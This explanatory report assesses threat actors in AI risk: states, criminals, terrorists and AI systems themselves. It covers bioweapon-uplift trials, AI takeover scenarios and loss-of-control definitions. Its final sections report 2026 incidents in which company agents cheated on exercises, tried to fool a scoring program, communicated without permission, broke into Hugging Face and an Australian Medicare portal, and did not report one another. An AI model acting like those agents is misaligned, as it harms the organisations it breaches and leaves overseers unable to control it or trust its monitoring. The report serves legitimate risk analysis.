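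Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign of a state, but later cases have made that inference much weaker. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) described a Russian-speaking group that used Claude to automate attacks on military intelligence targets in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and linked the group to known Russian espionage. The same report covered two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month, according to CyberScoop. RAND's lower levels may also need revision, because they measure an attacker partly by the number of skilled people involved. AI does less to narrow the gap in bribery, wiretaps, legal powers and physical force, where states keep most of their advantage.

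### War and weapons programmes

Martin considers war the largest threat from human misuse of AI, rating its severity high and its plausibility moderate. Martin acknowledges that these ratings rest on intuition but describes specific mechanisms. AI could help design weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. It could also make war more likely if automated systems misread an opponent's moves or weaken nuclear deterrence.

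Deterrence depends on each side believing that it could still strike back after an attack. If AI made it possible to track all of a country's missile submarines, that country's leaders might allow less time for deciding whether to launch, or hand part of that decision to software. A false alarm that an officer would once have questioned could then start a war, even if nobody wanted one and the AI worked as designed.

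This danger depends less on frontier AI than the race does. Russia has no leading developer but has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, and any nuclear state could automate its warning systems badly. Martin expects AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons to become dangerous soonest, followed by autonomous drones and automated command systems. States have far better laboratories for a biological weapons programme than terrorists do, but they also have populations and territory to lose if the weapon spreads.

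There is no wartime evidence of how AI systems would behave in a nuclear crisis, so researchers use games and simulations. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Races tended to destabilise the game's world, and cybersecurity often mattered a great deal. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, though these did not always hold. The people who reported these findings also ran the sessions and helped create the rules that players were responding to.

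Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, replaced the human players in a war game with AI. In each simulation, the same language model ran eight invented countries and chose their actions over 14 turns, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, one of which involved no crisis. All five models escalated at some point, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are long out of date, and real governments do not let a chatbot decide alone, so the results are a warning about delegating such decisions to AI rather than a forecast.

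In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, playing in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive. The models also behaved much the same whether told to play pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", which makes them poor substitutes for real leaders.

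Such exercises can reveal options and misunderstandings that planners missed, and comparisons like the last one can test whether a tool behaves the way people do. But they cannot give the probability of a war, because players know that nobody will die, and designers decide in advance which moves are possible and how well they work.

### Repression at home

A state can repress its people without a frontier AI developer or a nuclear arsenal, so many more states have the means to do it. Cameras, phone records and cheap automated analysis let a government watch more people than it could pay officers to follow. For *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered an app that police used in Xinjiang and found that the system behind it flagged people for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity.

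There is also evidence that such tools work. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese records of unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. Local authorities bought more of it after unrest, and unrest then fell. The companies that won the contracts then developed more products, including commercial ones, so repression helped pay for the technology. The study covers one country and an older kind of AI, and a fall in protest does not mean that people had fewer grievances.

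Other governments can buy AI capabilities they haven't developed themselves. WDBO reports that Anthropic's investigators found spyware vendors and state-sponsored propagandists among those who misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026.

This is still far from a catastrophe that spreads beyond one country or lasts for generations. Martin rates the plausibility of a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime as low, because totalitarian states are rare and a modest increase in authoritarian rule is more likely. One of Martin's routes to such a regime deserves attention in democracies too. A government might introduce mass surveillance for a good reason, to stop people from building dangerous AI, and then keep it for other purposes.

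### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Official documents from the two leading AI powers show how this can happen. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) presents AI as a race for global dominance that the United States must win, with economic and military benefits for the winner. It calls for tighter export controls and for protecting US developers from theft.

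The Chinese State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) describes AI as a new focus of international competition and aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is more cooperative in tone and asks countries, especially major ones, to be prudent about military AI. But it also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back, which is roughly how the Chinese government sees US export controls.

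Public documents are partly promotional, and neither government would publish its full military plans, but the documents do show what evidence each side has. An American analyst can cite GTG-1002 and the 2030 target, while a Chinese analyst can cite the export controls, the aim of dominance and the long record of US cyber operations. Each can rank the other state first without getting any facts wrong. If their governments speed up in response, each analyst will have new evidence for the ranking.

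Better security can worsen the same cycle. A heavily guarded data centre protects a model from theft, but it also stops a rival from seeing whether the owner has slowed development. That secrecy makes it more tempting to speed up covertly, as it does for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Governments that want restraint therefore need a way to show it without making their models easier to steal.

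The two governments may pose unequal threats, and a rival's threat may be real. Analysts can guard against the bias by asking the same questions about their own state's means, motive, checks and record as they ask about a rival's. These include what their state could do to companies on its own soil, a question RAND set aside.

The argument against treating states mainly as threats is that only they can impose rules on every company at once. A state can require a licence, inspect a data centre, fine a developer or prosecute its managers. Cloud providers and chip makers can also stop supplying a developer, but they lose revenue when they do, and so far the broadest restrictions on supply have come from export law. Anthropic argues that some precautions make sense only if rivals match them, which is in effect an argument for regulation, since no company can force its competitors to take the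 same precautions.

A government's power to slow down an AI developer is useful only if the government wants to use it, and the government may also be the developer's customer or rely on it to beat a foreign rival. Analysts therefore have to examine which parts of the state can overrule others. A regulator that can delay a model the defence ministry wants is a real check on companies, but if the ministry can overrule the regulator, the state is closer to being another competitor in the race.

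## Assessing criminals, terrorists and lone attackers

No criminal gang, terrorist group or lone attacker has trained a frontier model, and none can order a developer to hand one over. They depend on AI that someone else built, which they have to buy, jailbreak, steal or download. Analysts still worry about them because there are many of them and because a pathogen or malware can spread far beyond the reach of the person who released it.

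### Four kinds of attacker

Profit-seeking criminals need victims who can pay. A gang that blacks out a country also attracts far more police attention than one that extorts a single company. Criminals therefore usually seek to do harm well short of a catastrophe, and the main danger is that they cause more than they intended, as the gang in the Larkfield example did. They could also sell a stolen model or a hacking tool to someone with worse intentions.

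Terrorist groups with political aims may want to kill many people, but most would not press Torres's button, because they want something afterwards, such as a state of their own or a change in the law. A pandemic would kill their supporters along with everyone else. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) point out in *Existential Terrorism* that terrorists who want to change their country's abortion policy would have no reason to stop anyone from averting a global disaster.

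A few groups do want mass death. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three sets of beliefs that could lead a group to want this. Some groups think a corrupt world has to be destroyed to make way for a better one, and some extreme environmentalists think nature would be better off without people. The third is the philosophical view that reducing suffering matters above all, which could make ending human life seem kind. No violent group is known to have adopted this view explicitly. Even beliefs like these limit which weapons a group would use. A radical environmental group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of revolutionaries, so it had no use for weapons that would leave the planet uninhabitable.

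Lone attackers can have any of these motives or one that nobody else shares. Kallenborn and Ackerman think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would almost certainly choose to exterminate humanity. They are reassured that one person would find this much harder than a group would, and that a group usually needs members who all want the same thing. Each recruit could also back out or go to the police.

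AI could help attackers who are held back by the lack of a microbiologist or programmer, if a model could do that specialist's work. Unlike a would-be dictator, who has to replace an army, a lone attacker may need AI to replace only three or four colleagues.

### What companies record about criminal use

The best public evidence on criminal use comes from AI companies that investigate their own customers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Another, who seemed unable to write ransomware without help, used Claude to produce it and sold it for $400 to $1,200. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that the malicious users it had caught were mostly adding AI to their existing methods, which made them faster but gave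 them no new kind of attack. In November 2025 Google's threat intelligence group described malware that queries a language model while it runs, some of it still experimental, and a growing underground market in AI tools for criminals.

Nearly all of this is fraud, theft and extortion. The case closest to a catastrophe involves trained scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Their intent is unclear from this wording, because much legitimate research on pathogens could also support a weapons programme.

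These reports can establish that a type of misuse happens, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. A company sees only what happens on its own service, so it will never see an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer, and it may not notice careful attackers who disguise their requests. The company also chooses which cases to publish, and it has reasons to prefer those in which its investigators did well. If it reports twice as many cases as the year before, crime may have doubled, but the company may equally have gained customers or improved its detection.

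The reports also rarely show uplift, which is how much AI raises someone's chance of success compared with other tools. The extortionist might have succeeded without Claude, perhaps with fewer victims. The ransomware seller's case is better evidence of uplift, since he apparently lacked the skill to do the work himself.

### Three pathways to existential harm

Kallenborn and Ackerman asked whether terrorists could destroy humanity or cause a global collapse of civilisation. They found three ways this could happen.

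In an existential attack, the terrorists cause the disaster themselves. Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that terrorists could plausibly make and use on this scale, because a contagious organism copies and spreads itself. Terrorists could not get enough nuclear weapons, but they might trick nuclear states into using theirs, for example by staging an attack and framing a rival government for it. A superintelligent AI is a more speculative weapon. If building one takes a vast data centre, as training a frontier model does now, the terrorists would need an insider.

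An existential spoiler stops other people from averting a disaster already on its way. A sympathiser at a space agency might sabotage a mission to deflect an asteroid, or someone might remove the safeguards from a dangerous AI system. This takes much less skill than a direct attack, but it works only if the other danger exists and there is no time to repair the damage. In the interview *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (Stone, 2023), Ackerman said that spoilers are much more plausible than terrorists causing such harm directly.

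In the systemic harm pathway, the terrorists neither want nor expect a global disaster. A large attack might lead a government to ban research that would later have helped against a natural pandemic. It might also lead a government to neglect other dangers for years, as Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest the United States could if it reacted as it did after 11 September 2001. In another of their examples, a state hurriedly removes the safeguards on a superintelligent AI to hunt down a terrorist group, and the AI becomes the greater threat. The state does most of the damage in that case, so an analyst who lists only the terrorists would miss the more important actor.

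Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists' ambition has vastly exceeded their capability and that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. They base this on reasoning about what each pathway requires and on a few failed attempts. Their judgement dates from 2023, and they name AI as one of the advances that could lower the barriers considerably.

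#### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known failed attempt was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that the cult had to bring about the apocalypse. After Aum failed to win seats in parliament, it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device to cause earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Aum had money, its own laboratories and members with scientific degrees, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody.

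Aum may not have wanted human extinction, despite its reputation. Kallenborn and Ackerman count it among groups that have sought to destroy civilisation, but in their account Asahara expected to emerge from the final war as a new Christ, and he would have needed survivors to lead. The subway attack probably had a more immediate purpose, since the cult expected police raids and chose lines that ran to Tokyo's government district.

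Whether a group expects to survive its own attack affects which weapons it would want. A group that does should avoid a pathogen it can't protect its members from, while a group that wants human extinction would have no reason to. Aum Shinrikyo is solid evidence that a wealthy group will try to kill on a very large scale, but weaker evidence that anyone with comparable resources has tried to kill everyone.

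For AI, the most important question about Aum's biological programme is why it failed. If the cult's members lacked knowledge that a model could now supply, the next such group might succeed, but a chatbot might help much less if they lacked practical laboratory skill.

### Testing AI help in a laboratory

Written tests suggest that AI could be very useful to attackers. According to the research organisation METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. But these tests measure what a model knows, and an attacker would still have to use its answers to work with real cells and equipment.

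*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether novices can do this. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks, with goals but no instructions. Three of the tasks made up the core sequence for producing a virus from its genetic code. The trial used a type of virus common in gene therapy for these tasks.

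Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group's completion rate was also higher at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even slightly reduced the chance of success,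 but it probably did not triple it.

During the trial, participants with access to AI came to see it as less useful than they had first thought, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

An experiment on computer-based biology tasks had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the same test on their own, so the novices with AI did only about half as well as the models alone.

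#### Was it the hands or the advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chats and notebooks of participants in the laboratory trial and found that bad advice explained part of the failure. Many readers had taken the trial as proof that practical skill is the real barrier. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them together, a problem that a computer can solve. The original analysis recorded that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began the final step with a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

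Those 12 successes are 21% of the 56, which makes the bench work look very difficult, but 41% of the 29 who chose correctly. The second figure may overstate the novices' ability, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the bench. Still, it suggests that both the models' errors and the novices' lack of practice held them back. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these errors. Better advice would help with such errors, but novices could still lack practice however good the models become.

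Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), is older and far smaller. The trial by Hong and colleagues is therefore the best evidence available, but it tested models that are now more than a year behind the frontier. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do without attracting attention.

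### What developers report about newer models

Developers now assume that their best models could help with known weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making existing chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached "CB-2", which covers new weapons, because its weaknesses limit how well it can substitute for scarce human experts.

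In November, Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, though by a somewhat smaller margin. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with the model. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which technical details mattered. Zvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would cross the threshold.

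OpenAI's tests have started to cover practical laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can complete by itself, using harmless organisms. If models could run real automated laboratories, a novice's lack of hands-on skill would matter much less.

A developer that tests its own model has reasons to want either result, because a finding of danger brings costly safeguards but also advertises the model as powerful. The stronger reason for caution about such tests is that exercises with specialist teams show how much a model helps experts, and provide little evidence about how much it would help a lone novice.

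### From skill to casualties

Even a large uplift would not translate directly into deaths, because few people want to start an epidemic and some of those who try would get caught. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models this for individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus. The model starts with the number of people who have some relevant education, then estimates how many of them could make a virus, how many would get past the authorities and how many would try in a given year. It estimates that about one in five attacks would grow into an epidemic and that about 2.5 million people would die, with a very wide range around the number of deaths.

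Righetti compares today's risk with the risk in a future where AI passes two thresholds. The first is that, in a trial, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is that experts judge that AI can help produce satisfactory attack plans.

| | Baseline | AI past both thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory biologists with a PhD who could make a virus | 30,000 of 150,000 | 60,000 |
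| Science and engineering graduates who could | 200,000 of 20 million | 2.2 million |
| Other people who could | 200,000 of 200 million | 2 million |
| Chance per year of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The biologists' numbers only double, while the other two groups grow about tenfold. In this model, most of the added danger comes from people who could not do the work today, so trials with novices matter even if experts gain more from AI in absolute terms. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which Righetti co-authored, did not find a gain close to 10 points in the core sequence.

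The estimates of how many people would try are the weakest part of the analysis. Righetti estimates that roughly three in ten million of the biologists would try each year, and no historical record could confirm a number that small. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters arrived at similar figures, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, but they did so after reviewing Righetti's report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

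Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gave a smaller ratio than Righetti. They thought that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, an outbreak caused by people would become about twice as likely. The increase should be smaller because their estimate covers outbreaks with any human cause, including ones unrelated to lone attackers.

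People inside the industry sound more alarmed. Axios reports that almost every AI leader it asks in private names an engineered pathogen as the worst danger. It also describes a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and its category could include attacks by states. Neither finding estimates what terrorists or lone attackers will do.

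### How long a restricted capability stays restricted

Restricting access to a closed model keeps a capability from attackers only until an open-weight model offers it too.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Late-2026 estimates of the lag for Chinese models range from three to nine months. Even a short lag matters because progress is fast. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. At that rate, a model three months behind would have about 77% of the leader's performance, and one nine months behind about 46%.

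An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, not the most capable one, and that threshold stays fixed while open-weight models improve. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and its developer blocks all such requests. If open-weight models lag by six months, one could do the same in July, and from then on the developer's safeguards would protect only against people who didn't know about the open-weight model.

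Something like this may already have happened at a lower level. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons. If the lag is nine months or less, models about as capable as those of mid-2025 have been available to download since the spring of 2026. Hong and colleagues tested models from roughly mid-2025 with the filters off, so their modest result may better describe what an unskilled attacker can get from a free model today than what he could get from a frontier model.

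The lag on general tests may not hold for biology, since an open-weight developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data. The lag could also grow if Chinese developers ran short of chips or stopped publishing their best weights. The largest open-weight models need servers that few lone attackers own, though attackers can rent them.

Delaying attackers' access to a capable model by a few months helps more against some attackers than others. The companies with early access to Mythos could repair flaws in their software, and a criminal who later downloads an equally capable model couldn't exploit the repaired flaws. Vaccines and systems for detecting new diseases usually take years to build. A six-month delay could therefore greatly reduce the threat from an extortion gang while barely changing the threat from someone who wants to release a virus.

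## Assessing AI systems and harm with no single culprit

Analysts worry about companies, leaders, states and criminals mostly because of what they might use an AI system to do. The system itself becomes a threat actor only when it both pursues a goal that its makers did not choose and can plan and act on that goal. A navigation program that directs a driver into a lake does not qualify, because it has no goal of its own. Neither does a chatbot that says it wants freedom but can only answer questions, because it cannot act on that goal.

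The objection that blaming an AI system excuses its makers has some force here, because even a goal that nobody chose results from choices the developer made in training. After a dog bites someone, a vet examines the dog to judge whether it will bite again, and a court asks what the owner knew and did. Analysts likewise have to study both the system, to predict what it will do, and its developer, to decide who should answer for it.

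### Whose conduct matters in a takeover

Human actions would matter in an AI takeover too, but whose actions mattered would depend on how the takeover happened. Researchers have written several detailed takeover stories, which differ mainly in how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take control, and how the systems come to have the wrong goals. The last column of the table lists the people whose actions matter most in each story.

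| Story | Speed | Systems | What the systems pursue | Whose conduct matters most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Brain in a box" | Sudden | One | A badly chosen target, or an unrelated goal picked up in training | The developer |
| "Flash economy" | Months | Several | Maximum production in their industries | Whoever spreads the breakthrough; governments |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | Years | Many | Measurable targets, such as fewer reported crimes | Organisations that hand decisions to AI |
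| "Another (outer) alignment failure story" | Years | Many | A world that looks good to human judges | Developers and regulators who patch each failure |
| "Production web" | Years | Many | Maximum output | Competing firms; regulators |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Years | Many | Unrelated goals that make influence useful | Developers who test the systems; their customers |
| Slow takeover by one system | Years | One | Varies | The government or research group that builds up a lead |

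In the first story, a single system rapidly becomes far more capable than people and takes control before anyone can correct it. Competition may explain why its developer skimped on safety, but once the system is out, no customer, rival or regulator has time to intervene. An analyst who expects this kind of takeover should concentrate on how one developer trains, tests and decides to release its systems.

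In most of the slow stories, people give AI systems power before the systems could seize it. Firms, police forces and ministries adopt them over several years because they work well. Smaller failures often give warning along the way, but many people in these stories carry on, mainly because any firm or country that holds back falls behind its competitors. The customers who buy the systems and the regulators who allow them therefore matter as much as the developers.

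The speed of AI progress doesn't always determine how many systems are involved in a takeover. In "Flash economy", AI leaps ahead within months, but several organisations get the breakthrough because someone leaks or publishes it. A researcher who had no part in the later disaster may therefore have made the decisive choice. In the slow takeover by one system, a government or research group centralises AI research and gains a long lead, so the officials who ordered the centralisation could be as important as the engineers.

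Whom an analyst should examine also depends on how the system's goals went wrong. Suppose a police force tells a system to reduce reported crime, and the system discourages people from reporting it. Someone chose a bad target, and the analyst can find out who. But training could also produce a system with an unrelated goal that behaves well only because it expects its developer to shut it down otherwise. In that case the target may have been sensible, and the analyst has to ask how hard the developer looked for hidden goals.

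In these stories, the more careful people are and the less they compete, the more capable and the harder to correct an AI system has to be for a takeover to succeed. The list of stories is also incomplete. In one survey, AI safety and governance researchers thought that "Brain in a box" and the two parts of "What failure looks like" covered only about half of the existential catastrophes that AI might cause.

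### Breaches by companies' own agents in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found that their agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had entered other organisations' computers without permission. These incidents are the best evidence so far on AI systems as actors. The two best-documented incidents involved OpenAI.

The larger of the two began on 8 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the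 road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

The other case involved a single agent with an ordinary task. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. The case shows that an agent may break into a system even when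 its task has nothing to do with hacking.

### What the agents were after

Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but they usually went ahead anyway. Wijk and his co-investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reported this after examining about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Earlier accounts had made the agents sound almost innocent. Fortune (2026) reported in July, a month before these findings were published, that the agents were just completing a task and might not even have considered their work cheating.

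They did so largely because many of the exercises had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon got the right answers by cheating, but believed that a scoring program would also check how they got them. Most of those who attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool that program. OpenAI's version of it made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

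Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted to learn about the scoring program or get access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in shared computers or login details. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents (an agent could have several reasons). These counts are rough because the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the reasons and did not have time to check its work closely, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drove its behaviour.

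The agents' interest in login details resembles a mechanism in many takeover stories, in which a system seeks power because power is useful for almost any goal. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped thinking about their own exercises and looked for access and information that might help the group. Unlike the systems in those stories, however, the agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, and some agreed to experiments that would almost certainly ruin their own chances because the results would help others. They also showed no sign of planning to escape human control permanently.

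A separate concern is that the agents did not report one another. More than 90% of those using the message board at the height of the attack took part in it. One refused because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another stopped a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But the investigators found at most six agents that considered telling a human, and none did. Developers increasingly rely on AI models to monitor other AI models, and models that behaved like these agents would be unreliable monitors.

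The investigation could not settle how far the agents would go. The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on a list of questions that left out whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances and how training had produced their behaviour. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. If it was a warning shot, that would be some evidence for the slow takeover stories, in which failures become visible before a disaster, though it wouldn't rule out a sudden jump in ability later.

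### Who answered for the breaches

OpenAI traced the attack to four patterns in its agents' behaviour: cheating for a higher score, persisting with exercises that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on other agents' goals. Complex cheating became more common as the main model was trained, and the training rewarded it. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

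An analyst can call the agents actors without excusing OpenAI. Nobody at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face, but the company trained them, gave them impossible exercises and did not act on warning signs that some of its staff had already seen.

Legal responsibility is much less clear. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. That may well be true, but a company that knew its agents were getting past their restrictions and continued the tests could still be negligent.

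The Australian case exposed a gap in the law. OpenAI identified the breach by 12 August, in a retrospective review of its agents' activity, but did not report it until 10 September, when it wrote to a public inbox for security tips. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that companies could decide for themselves whether to report such breaches.

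HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. Australian police told parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they have not judged whether OpenAI did anything wrong. The government now plans to consider an offence of failing to prevent such conduct. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". Such an offence would answer the objection about excuses, because prosecutors could treat the system as the cause and still hold the company to account.

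### Degrees of lost control

Whether these incidents count as a loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The July attack fits this description because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the attack because OpenAI did regain control.

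Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose three degrees instead. They rank events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop).

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain.
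- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

The boundary between the first two is an economic loss of about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation.

Both of OpenAI's breaches appear to be deviations. Neither OpenAI's account nor the Australian documents indicate losses near $1.4 billion, and Hugging Face and OpenAI stopped the July agents. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July, but agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to intervene.

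The Medicare breach fits the scale less well. It did little damage, but OpenAI took almost two months to discover it. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic loss for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show an event that is minor but hard to detect. An agent that quietly kept its access for a year would score low on this measure until it caused a large economic loss.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. The least damaging came to about $30 billion and four ended in human extinction, so all 12 lie well above the threshold, while the real incidents lie below it. Analysts have no examples in between, which makes it hard to say how easily a deviation could grow.

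The degree also describes the harm done, not how dangerous the system was. The July agents were looking for clues about a test, and the systems they reached held AI models and datasets. Equally skilled and persistent agents with access to a power grid could have caused a disaster. Stix and colleagues therefore look at where a system is deployed, what resources it can reach and what permissions it has. They leave the gradual disempowerment of humanity out of their scale because it is so uncertain.

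### Harm that nobody intends

Several systems can do harm together even if none of them is out of control. In the 2010 flash crash, which Critch and Russell classify under diffusion of responsibility, each trading program broadly did what its owner wanted. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

US authorities did charge a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel. But economists still dispute how much he contributed, and his orders could not have caused such a crash in a market without thousands of fast automated traders. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, years before authorities charged him.

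Critch and Russell imagine a slower case in which employers start using a freely available program to predict whether job applicants will be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, so more of them steal to get by. The police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, and the arrests that follow make its predictions look accurate. Every user has a plausible reason to trust the program, and together they create much of the crime it predicts.

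Their "production web" scenario extends this to the whole economy. Software companies sell AI assistants that help managers make decisions, and managers find that the assistants can do nearly all of a manager's work. Firms that automate become faster and cheaper, and prefer to deal with other automated firms. Firms that keep human staff go out of business. For years most people are better off, because prices fall and many workers who lose their jobs get generous payments.

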